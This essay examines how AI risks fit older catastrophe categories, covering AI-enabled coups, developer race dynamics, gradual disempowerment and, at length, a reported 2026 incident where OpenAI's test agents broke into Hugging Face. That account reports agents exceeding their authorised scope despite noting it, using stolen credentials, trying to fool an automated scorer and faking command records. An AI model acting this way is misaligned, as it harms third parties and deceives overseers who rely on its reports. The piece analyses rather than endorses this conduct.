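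Competition between developers would also help. If several companies had equally good AI, they could check one another's systems and nobody would have an overwhelming advantage. Davidson and colleagues accept this, but expect rising costs and faster progress to leave fewer companies at the front. However, a dataset they cite from the research group Epoch AI points the other way, since four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. Competition also wouldn't stop a president who controlled all the army's AI, whichever companies had supplied it.

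80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* lists surveillance among the ways AI could help dictators, but Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that AI cannot reliably identify unknown opponents because there are so few of them. In a population of a million where one citizen in 10,000 is a real threat, a system that is 99% accurate would catch 99 of the 100 threats but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. Citizens also learn to avoid whatever the system looks for, and local officials distort the data to please their superiors.

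False positives would be less of a problem in screening candidates for the party leadership, the people Caplan worried about. If one in five were a secret sceptic, about 96% of those flagged by the same test would be real sceptics, and a regime that killed on suspicion could tolerate the errors. Candidates would still try to learn how to pass the test.

Anastasopoulos and Lian also describe Iran, where AI cameras failed to make women obey the dress code or to prevent huge protests in January 2026. The government survived through extreme violence, including live ammunition and help from foreign militias. That violence still required people willing to fire, and Davidson and colleagues worry about AI that could do the same work.

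A plotter would also have to trust the AI. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the report, thought that using AI to seize power would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take that power for itself. Davidson and colleagues agree that this could happen. A coup might succeed for a while, until an AI that had only pretended to be loyal removed the new ruler. The risk might deter a cautious plotter, but not one who wrongly believed that the AI was loyal.

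### Safeguards that concentrate control

Measures against other dangers from AI can make a coup easier. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a 2026 forum post, argues that a plotter would need fewer people to cause targeted disruption with Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for public release. The post calls Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme, a useful response. Restricting access keeps a model away from terrorists but gives the few people who can use it an advantage over everyone else.

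Davidson and colleagues therefore want different rules for different AI abilities. Companies would share strategic advice widely, give hacking tools first to the people who defend critical systems, and let several government bodies oversee military research. No single person would control any of these abilities. They also oppose merging AI development into one government project unless other risks make it necessary. A single project could spend more on safety and protect its models better against theft, but nobody outside it would be able to check its work.

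Companies also keep versions of their models without the usual refusals, for research. In the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the Alignment Forum, a reader suggested never producing such versions. Someone replied that this was plausible, since a company could make one for a particular test and then delete it.

A determined leader might remove the safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that other powerful people would resist some of the changes, and that many leaders would try to seize power only if they came across an easy opportunity.

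Spreading power has its own risks. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue that free societies need a state strong enough to govern but not strong enough to dominate. Very capable AI could produce a despotic state, or one too weak to stand up to private groups that have their own AI. Phoenix and Treder described the same problem in Bostrom and Ćirković's book, where they warned that attempts to prevent a nanotechnology war might lead to dictatorship, and that attempts to prevent dictatorship might lead to war. Caplan worried most about the state becoming too strong. He thought exaggerated fears of disaster could be used to justify a world government, which might be a greater threat than the disasters themselves.

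### A danger without a design error

The successful coup that Davidson and colleagues describe need not involve either of Yudkowsky's two kinds of failure. The plotter wants an obedient AI and gets one, so he has not built the wrong thing, and it does what he expects. Better engineering would make his coup more likely to succeed. An account based on design error can explain how a plotter might lose power to his own AI, but it does not explain how he might use AI to win and keep power.

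Seizing power in this way is misuse, so it belongs in the book's section on hostile acts, even if the plotter believes he is preventing something worse. If Caplan had accepted Bostrom's suggestion, chapter 22 would have treated AI as a tool of conquest, and the book would have covered AI under both hostile acts and unintended consequences.

But the intention may be hard to identify at first. Davidson and colleagues think the most plausible plotter starts out wanting only a little more power. Caplan's world government begins democratically, perhaps to deal with environmental problems, and the people who vote for it could all do so without wanting a tyranny. The editors put his chapter under hostile acts, but their conclusion calls totalitarianism a "systemic" risk.

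## Competition between AI developers: harm without a culprit

Competition between AI developers could lead to disaster even if no one plots a coup or misunderstands a machine. Each developer might take risks it would rather avoid, because it expects its rivals to take them and doesn't want to fall behind. The catastrophe in Yudkowsky's chapter requires someone to misunderstand a machine. He wrote about a world with many developers, but he paid little attention to how they might affect one another.

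### Many builders in the 2008 chapter

Yudkowsky sorts plans for reducing risk by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one small group defects, and he calls such strategies unworkable. A majoritarian strategy requires most members of a large group, such as a country's voters, to act in a certain way, which can take decades. A local strategy requires only enough talent, will and money to complete one task. He usually prefers local strategies because raising $100 million is hard but far easier than changing world politics. Under this scheme, speeding up a good technology is a local task, while slowing down a dangerous one requires a majority and stopping it usually requires everyone.

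The right strategy for AI depends on how much damage a single system can do. If the first powerful AI could not cause a catastrophe by itself, and a majority of Friendly AIs could protect people from a few bad ones, ordinary laws might be enough. A legislature could make researchers publish their plans for keeping AI friendly, or penalise those whose AI caused damage. But if one AI could destroy humanity despite all the Friendly ones, and no AI could stop people from building more, everyone would have to refrain from building a dangerous one forever. Yudkowsky argues that someone would eventually build one, just as dealing through a deck eventually turns up the ace of clubs.

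Yudkowsky thinks a "first-mover effect" is more likely, in which the future depends on whichever AI first passes some threshold. For example, one AI might work out how proteins fold three days before its rival and use the lead to shut the rival down. People would then need to build only one Friendly AI, but they would have to build it "before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard".

This nearly describes a race, because the careful builders have to finish before the careless ones. But Yudkowsky treats each builder's carefulness as fixed and does not ask whether the need to hurry would make the careful ones cut corners.

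His remarks on hardware come closer to a structural account, which explains harm by the circumstances in which many people act. Faster computers make it easier to build an AI without understanding it, even if nobody in the computer industry does anything wrong. He imagines a benevolent international consortium that develops nanotechnology, prevents accidents with it and restricts its most dangerous uses. The consortium's immensely powerful nanocomputers, which seem to be among its safest products, still become widely available, and somebody uses them to build an unFriendly AI by brute force.

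Yudkowsky did not expect controls on supercomputers to prevent this, because "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". So he recognised a danger that arises from many people's ordinary work. In his account, though, one builder's mistake causes the disaster, and competition does not contribute to it.

### Railways, missiles and brakes

By 2019, people working on AI policy commonly sorted the risks of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, so investigators look for a careless engineer or a malicious user. They wanted analysts to also ask what had made the harm likely. After an avalanche, they suggested, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set off the snow.

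The First World War is one historical example. On one prominent interpretation, Europe's railway timetables were so interlocked that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. In that interpretation, this helped push countries into war even though many of their decisions were defensive. Historians still disagree about how much the railways mattered, but the trains ran as designed, and nobody had to misuse them for them to contribute to the war.

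AI could change the strategic environment in a similar way. Nuclear deterrence depends on each country being able to retaliate after an attack. If AI helped one country track another's submarines and mobile missiles, the second country might fear losing its weapons and feel pressure to strike early in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe leave open how plausible this scenario is. They see similar pressure in hacking, where AI may encourage countries to break into each other's networks first by helping attackers more than defenders.

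The environment can also affect how people build AI. In early 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars killed someone. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the project.

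Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish these cases by asking what would happen if one person behaved differently. In a structural case, the risk would hardly change. Their Uber example only partly fits, since an engineer who had left the emergency brake enabled would probably have saved a life. The missile example fits better, because a calmer general would still face an opponent who might strike first.

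Governments can relieve commercial pressure with regulations that bind every company, but no authority can do the same for countries. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who thought the United States would build fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from their speed. If officials on the other side reasoned the same way, a false rumour could lead both sides to start building these weapons.

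### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this kind of pressure into a mathematical model. Bostrom had co-edited the 2008 book five years earlier. The model includes something like Yudkowsky's first-mover effect, since the first AI is assumed to be so powerful that only the winner's choices matter, but the developers decide how careful to be. It has four main variables:

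- **Capability** is how good a developer is at building AI. Each developer gets a random value between 0 and a maximum called *µ*.
- **Safety** runs from 0, for no precautions, to 1, for complete safety. Each developer chooses its own level.
- **Enmity**, or *e*, is how much a developer minds losing. At 0 it does not care who builds the AI, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.
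- **Information** is what the developers know about capability: nothing, only their own, or everyone's.

Each developer's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the developer with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*.

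Suppose there are two developers, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither knows how capable either of them is. If both take every precaution, each has an even chance of winning and the winner's AI is certain to be safe. Each can therefore expect

0.5 × 1 = 0.5

Now suppose one of them lowers its safety to 0.8. It will win unless its rival is more capable by over 0.2, which gives it a 68% chance. Its expected payoff rises to

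0.68 × 0.8 = 0.544

while the careful rival's falls to 0.32. The rival therefore has a reason to cut corners too, and the first developer then has a reason to cut more. They stop at what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its own choice alone. For *n* developers who know nothing about capability, Armstrong and colleagues calculate the equilibrium safety level as

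*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*) = 1 / (1 × 2) = 0.5

If the formula gives more than 1, everyone is completely safe. Each developer now has an even chance of winning, and a winner succeeds half the time, so each can expect 0.25. Each could have expected twice as much if neither had cut corners, and the chance of a disaster has risen from zero to 50%.

Neither developer can do much about this alone, which makes it a structural risk by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test. If one went back to complete safety, it would win only one race in eight and its payoff would fall to 0.125. The other would win the remaining seven and cause a disaster in half of them, so the overall chance of disaster would drop only from 50% to about 44%.

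Putting other numbers into the formulas, with *µ* still at 1, gives the following chances of disaster:

| Developers | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between developers always makes the race more dangerous, and adding developers usually does too. The exception is when each developer knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak developers take risks, and a weak developer seldom wins against many others. A larger *µ*, meaning that capability matters more, makes the race safer because developers gain less by cutting corners. When *µ* is close to zero, they take no precautions at all.

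Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the danger. A developer that knows it is weak will take fewer precautions to catch up. When everyone's capability is public, the leader will also take fewer precautions if the runner-up is close behind. The leader's safety level then equals its lead divided by enmity, so if enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead takes only 30% of full precautions.

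The model was not fitted to data, and its percentages are not forecasts for real companies. It also leaves out laws and the customers a company could lose if it became known for carelessness. An enmity of 1 is extreme, because it means that a developer considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster. Halving the enmity removes the risk in the example with two developers who know nothing about capability. The result therefore depends partly on how the developers feel about each other, for which people might reasonably blame them.

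But the model shows a gap in Yudkowsky's argument. The builders he describes cause a catastrophe because they are mistaken about their AI. The developers in the race know exactly how large the risk is and take it anyway, so correcting their beliefs about AI would not help.

The model also makes it harder to decide how many developers there should be. Davidson and colleagues wanted several equally capable companies so that none could seize power, but in this model a close race between equals is the most dangerous kind.

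### Anthropic's pledge to pause

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its original 2023 safety policy to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its AI reached the next level of capability. It dropped this commitment on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

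Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Semafor quoted an executive who saw no sense in making unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The leader in the race model behaves in much the same way when everyone's capability is public, taking as much care over safety as its lead allows. The resemblance doesn't show that Anthropic was right, or that competition was its real reason. A company that found the promise too expensive could have given the same explanation.

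By June, Anthropic was saying it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks a coordinated pause might be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry. He notes that each company may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking all developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, but no company stopped.

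The companies might also break the law by agreeing to pause. American competition law forbids some agreements between competitors to limit output, whatever their reasons, and a court might treat a joint pause as one of these. The Supreme Court has also rejected safety as a defence, in a case where a society of engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding was justified because cheap engineering endangered the public. Felstead pointed out that the features that would make a pause effective, such as firm commitments, monitoring and penalties, would also help prove that the companies had made an illegal agreement. A law requiring companies to stop at specified thresholds would largely remove the problem, but he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.

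### The open letter and Amodei's plan

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to control it. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A version of the letter lists 1,171 signatories, and IFP, an American think tank, later counted more than 1,300.

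Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the companies to players in a game where each gains by betraying the other, though both would prefer to cooperate. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, likened what was coming to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Yudkowsky had made the same comparison in 2008 and concluded that somebody must get the design right, whereas Gao concluded that the developers must coordinate to slow down.

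The letter is unusual evidence for a structural risk because the people who might cause the harm described it in advance and said they could not prevent it alone. They also had an interest in describing it this way, since it makes government responsible for the remedy. Many of them could have refused to do the work, so they were less helpless than the letter might suggest.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for three measures:

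- Each leading company would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stood in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

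Anthropic committed to the independent evaluators immediately, without waiting for anyone else. Amodei wrote that the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense because the AI of the time was too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that researchers could now use an extra year or two to make AI safer.

Letting in evaluators is a local strategy by Yudkowsky's definition. Limits on progress are majoritarian, and whether they would protect anyone depends on what a single company or country could do if it ignored them. Amodei's plan also depends on having few developers to coordinate. Yudkowsky thought hardware controls were hopeless because the materials for AI were already everywhere. But the most capable systems have since needed vast amounts of computing power, which makes their developers easier to find.

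The heads of rival companies responded quickly. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to let in evaluators, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support as well. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance.

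Others suspected the companies of using safety to protect their own position. On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls and outside audits. *Incumbent Advantage*, a newsletter article, points out that the accord is 308 words long, names no auditors and sets no deadlines or penalties. Its terms are weaker than what the companies had publicly demanded that month. The article argues that if Congress later turned the accord into law, the signatories would already comply, while smaller competitors would have to pay for new safety teams and audits.

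Both explanations could be true. A rule that applied to every developer could prevent a race to cut corners and still suit the companies that helped write it. The race model does not show whether such a rule would do more good than harm, because it treats fewer competitors as a benefit and leaves out what customers or citizens might lose.

### What the companies did in November

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Two would directly limit the speed of AI development, by preventing AI from fully taking over its own improvement and by pacing progress at the frontier. The other three cover risk assessments, testing and audits, and independent evaluators inside the companies. He still opposed stopping or pausing AI development altogether, partly because he did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. In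 the race model, this corresponds to high enmity towards those states.

Anthropic also slowed down a little on its own. Landymore reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. UA.News added in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) that Anthropic continued smaller research projects during the delay, which would make up for some of the lost time. The company had gone public on 19 November, so it now had new investors to answer to.

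OpenAI published its own statement a few hours after Amodei's. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, OpenAI said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at a "real competitive cost", and that it often made safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. It wanted shared standards, which The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* described as a way to avoid putting cautious companies at a disadvantage.

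These delays are evidence against the simplest version of the race, in which no developer can risk slowing down first. But they were short, and both companies were near the front. The evidence would be stronger if a company gave up its lead, or if one already behind chose to wait.

OpenAI also promised to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, which it considers the closest thing it has to a measure of a model's IQ. In the race model, publishing information about capability increases the risk because it can show a leader that others are close behind. Independent evaluators would instead reveal how careful a company is. Armstrong and colleagues thought developers might escape the equilibrium by agreeing to be safer, and evaluators could help them check that everybody kept the agreement.

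Amodei believes Anthropic can also improve its rivals' behaviour by competing with them, which he calls a "Race to the Top". The company asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and he says those employers then become more interested in them. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore running two races at once and drawing others into both. He thinks the safety gains don't justify the acceleration, because even Anthropic's safety practices are far from adequate.

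ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from them. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and could not simply keep up their old pace. The article concludes that limits on American developers would reduce their lead but probably not eliminate it. These estimates are uncertain, but they count against the common expectation that any American slowdown would hand the lead to China.

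### Losing influence without a disaster

OpenAI's November statement also warned that people could lose control of an AI even if it were perfectly aligned. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, had made a similar argument in detail. They think economies, cultures and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's participation. An employer needs workers, and a government needs people to pay taxes and staff its offices. As AI replaces people in these roles, workers and citizens lose the influence that came from being needed.

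Competition would make it hard to resist replacing people with AI. A company that kept its human staff might lose business to rivals that had replaced theirs with cheaper AI, and a country that insisted on human officials might fall behind its neighbours. Changes in one area would also encourage changes in another. Companies with great wealth and few workers could influence politics, and AI that produced much of a country's culture could make people more willing to accept these changes. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could permanently lose control of their future this way. That would be an existential catastrophe under the 2008 book's definition if it also left their lives drastically worse.

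Critics doubt that people would let this happen if AI did what they asked. Citizens would still have votes and property, and they could ask their own AI systems for warnings and advice. If those systems deceived them, the cause would be ordinary misalignment. If a few owners became rich and ignored everyone else, the problem would be inequality between people, not humanity's loss of control.

The criticism is strong against any claim that disempowerment is inevitable, but good advice may not be enough to prevent it. Each developer in the race model already knows that everyone would be better off if nobody cut corners. Similarly, a company could be accurately warned about replacing its workers and still replace them because its competitors had. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about incentives. Nobody can yet say how far the process would go before voters or governments interrupted it.

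### A cause or a kind of harm?

Competition often causes harm by making accidents or misuse more likely, so structural risk is hard to treat as a separate third category. If a company rushes out an AI that then escapes its control, the result is an accident, whatever caused the rush. The Uber crash was an accident in the same sense.

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, accepts much of this objection. People could reserve the term for risks with especially important structural causes, but the category would have vague boundaries, because nearly every accident happens in a company with a budget and a deadline, and most criminals respond to incentives. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote of a structural "perspective" that should complement the other two, so the objection applies mainly to people who later turned it into a separate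 category.

Some cases fit neither of the later categories, accidents and misuse. In gradual disempowerment, every AI might work as intended for an owner who meant no harm. The 2008 book's heading of "unintended consequences" is broad enough to include this, as it does climate change, so on this point the book's division works better than the later one. However, Yudkowsky's argument about mistaken design would not explain why such a case belonged under that heading.

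Developers can be at fault even when there is no single culprit. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would call the race a commons risk, because the developers foresee the harm without intending it. In the two-developer example, a company that knowingly accepts a 50% chance of disaster is reckless in the ordinary sense, even though taking every precaution itself would lower the chance only to about 44% if its rival carried on as before.

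A structural cause can also lead to a hostile act. If a government launched its missiles because it feared that AI had revealed their location and that they would be destroyed, *Global Catastrophic Risks* would presumably have put the war in Part IV, on hostile acts, even though the government attacked mainly out of fear of being attacked.

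## The 2026 Hugging Face attack: hostile conduct nobody ordered

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were copies of OpenAI's models that could run programs and work for days without supervision. No person had chosen to attack Hugging Face, whereas a government that launches its missiles out of fear has still chosen to attack. OpenAI had not told the agents to break in, and it did not connect them with the break-in until a week after the attack ended.

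Willison (2026) calls the incident an "accidental attack" in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The 2008 book has no place for such an event, because Bostrom and Ćirković put harm that nobody wanted in Part III and attacks in Part IV. Hugging Face was certainly attacked, and the agents worked towards the attack for days, but OpenAI did not intend it.

### From a test to a break-in

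Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out its investigation with help from the research group Redwood Research.

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. No model has solved 198 of the tasks, so some seem impossible. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to find out what the models could do without them. An unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, did most of what followed. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers were already using with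 more safeguards, played a smaller part.

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but on 8 July they began leaving messages for one another in a system that supplied them with software packages. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents with hopeless tasks had the most reason to look for help. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test, but OpenAI found they accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

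Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. They did not submit them, because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would review the record of their work and disqualify any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They spent the next few days trying to fool this scorer. According to METR, OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have got full marks with the flags they already had.

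The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for information about the scorer. On 10 July one agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and it shared them on the board. The next day agents got into the company's servers, and others quickly joined until about 700 were taking part. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% joined in.

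The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private collections of code. Early on 12 July many of them, including the main organisers, stopped running at the same moment, and METR does not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. The staff contacted Hugging Face and learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with the attack.

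The harm was small by the standards of *Global Catastrophic Risks*. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face reported that the agents reached only five customer datasets, all of which seemed to be connected with ExploitGym or a similar test.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for the solutions to their tasks, but METR thinks they were mainly trying to understand how the scorer worked. METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records were the main motive for about 30%.

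These figures are rough because an AI model sorted the agents by motive, and METR did not have time to check its work closely. The two motives also overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt might show both how to solve a task and how the scorer judged it. The difference still matters, because an agent that learns to deceive the scorer could make every later result worthless, while stealing an answer spoils only one.

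METR found that agents had faked entries in about 7% of the records it examined. In these entries, an agent appeared to run one command but had run another, or had altered the result. All the examples METR noticed were small trials. The agents' written reasoning about the faking was aimed at the automated scorer, and METR found only weak signs that they wanted to deceive people.

Some agents were trying to help the others as well as improve their own scores. About a fifth of the 100 gave helping other agents as a reason for joining. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, to find out something useful for the rest.

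METR found that the agents often wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and continued anyway, writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These findings contradict early reports, which suggested that the agents had not understood what they were doing. Fortune (2026), for example, reported in July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking".

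A few agents held back. One decided that the attack was malicious and did not take part. Another would not restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, though it went on using stolen credentials. A third had access to somebody's email account and asked the board whether it should write to a researcher for permission to see a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this because it would mean manipulating a person, and the first agent obeyed. METR found that such scruples seldom changed what the agents did. It found three to six agents that considered alerting a human and none that tried.

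METR had only limited independence. It took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 and relied on those models to read most of the records. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and could not question the research model. OpenAI and METR agreed on the seven questions, but OpenAI set the dates they would cover and could remove confidential information. METR acknowledges it was aware that it might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, but it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, wanted outsiders to have the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get.

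### Three questions about intent

The 2008 division treats intent as a single question. This causes few problems with an earthquake or a bomb, because neither has aims of its own. With AI there are three questions: whether the developer intended the harm, whether a user intended it, and whether the system itself pursued it. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the users intended the harm and the developer did not. In the catastrophe Yudkowsky describes, the builders mean well, but the machine pursues something that destroys them.

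OpenAI, the developer, did not intend the break-in. It calls the agents' actions "unintended" and "a byproduct" of their attempts to solve the test. But it did intend them to attack software, and it had received several warnings that they might go beyond the software it had chosen.

The first warning came on 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note for any other agent that might have it: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" By 26 May agents had used the software system to reach the internet, and an internal team had noticed some of this behaviour. On 27 June staff following up a security alert found agents using the system as a message board during an ExploitGym test. The staff advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents overloaded the system and it failed. OpenAI took it offline, repaired the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July.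 The next day the agents found a new way to exchange messages.

OpenAI explains that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the importance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is more critical, reporting that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several warnings. On either account, the attack was unintended but foreseeable. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would probably call this an accident risk, their term for harm that a few people can foresee but do not intend.

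The agents had no outside user. The nearest equivalent was the OpenAI researchers who started the test, and they had asked the agents to attack only the assigned programs. Nobody lied to the agents about the purpose of the work, unlike in 2025, when hackers lied to Claude.

The agents pursued the break-in as a means of getting something else. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents planned the intrusion, divided up the work and looked for another way in whenever Hugging Face blocked them, so only the cost and alarm were side effects. Anyone who knew what the agents were looking for could have predicted that they would keep trying, but not how.

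OpenAI traces this behaviour to training. In one exercise, it asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of cheating became more common as training went on. This is close to what Yudkowsky called a technical failure. OpenAI wanted to reward agents for doing the task, but it rewarded them for passing a check, which they could sometimes pass without doing the task.

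OpenAI did not intend the attack, but the agents carried it out deliberately, at least in some sense. Whether it was unintended therefore depends on whose intentions count.

### Whether software can be hostile

California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he calls the event "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face" and dismisses talk of "rogue" systems "run amok" as science fiction. Many people would still describe the attack as "hostile artificial intelligence run amok", a phrase from the 2009 review of Bostrom and Ćirković's book.

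There is a serious argument for his wording. A hostile act requires intent, and there are reasons to doubt that a language model can intend anything. The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that running a program is never enough to give a machine understanding, however well it imitates a person who has it. On Searle's view, the agents that broke into Hugging Face had no intentions, just as a calculator has none when it finds a square root.

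The agents' written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. Models learn from text in which people explain what they want and why, so they would probably write such explanations whether or not they had anything like a desire. A model's explanation may also differ from what caused it to act.

The opposite view relies on what the agents did. Daniel Dennett, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), argued that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts its behaviour. The agents meet this standard fairly easily. Their mistaken belief about the scorer explains why they ignored the flags they already had, faked their records and went to Hugging Face, and those four days are hard to explain without it.

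Another philosopher, Michael Bratman, argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is more than a strong desire because it commits a person to a plan that guides later decisions and that the person does not keep reconsidering. METR describes a similar case, in which one agent promised to run an experiment that would probably wreck its task, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise. The first agent wrote that the loss would be irreversible but that fairness was a reason to go ahead. It seems to have decided to go ahead, although METR could not confirm that it did.

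Having intentions in Dennett's or Bratman's sense would not make the agents hostile. They showed no ill will towards Hugging Face and gained nothing from hurting it. OpenAI also reports that their behaviour depended heavily on the setting. In experiments after the incident, a model's tendency to break into systems outside its task could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and tools that OpenAI gives its commercial products. If OpenAI's preliminary results are right, clearer limits removed much of the problem, whereas they would not stop a determined enemy.

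However, people can commit hostile acts without hating anyone. The hackers of 2025 may have felt nothing about the companies they robbed. In Phoenix and Treder's example, a government that attacks before its rivals catch up does damage as a means to security. Such acts are hostile because the attacker knows the victim would object and goes ahead for some other aim. By that weaker standard, the agents' conduct was hostile if their written recognition that the attack was out of bounds counts as knowledge.

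The weaker standard seems more useful for classifying risks. It depends on what a system is trying to achieve and whether it continues despite having information that should stop it. Investigators can look for evidence of both, but they have no comparable way to find out whether a machine feels malice. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has proposed something similar. It wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious misbehaviour by agents and how training produced them. The quotation marks leave open whether agents really have motives, and companies could investigate without settling that question.

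### The attack under four schemes

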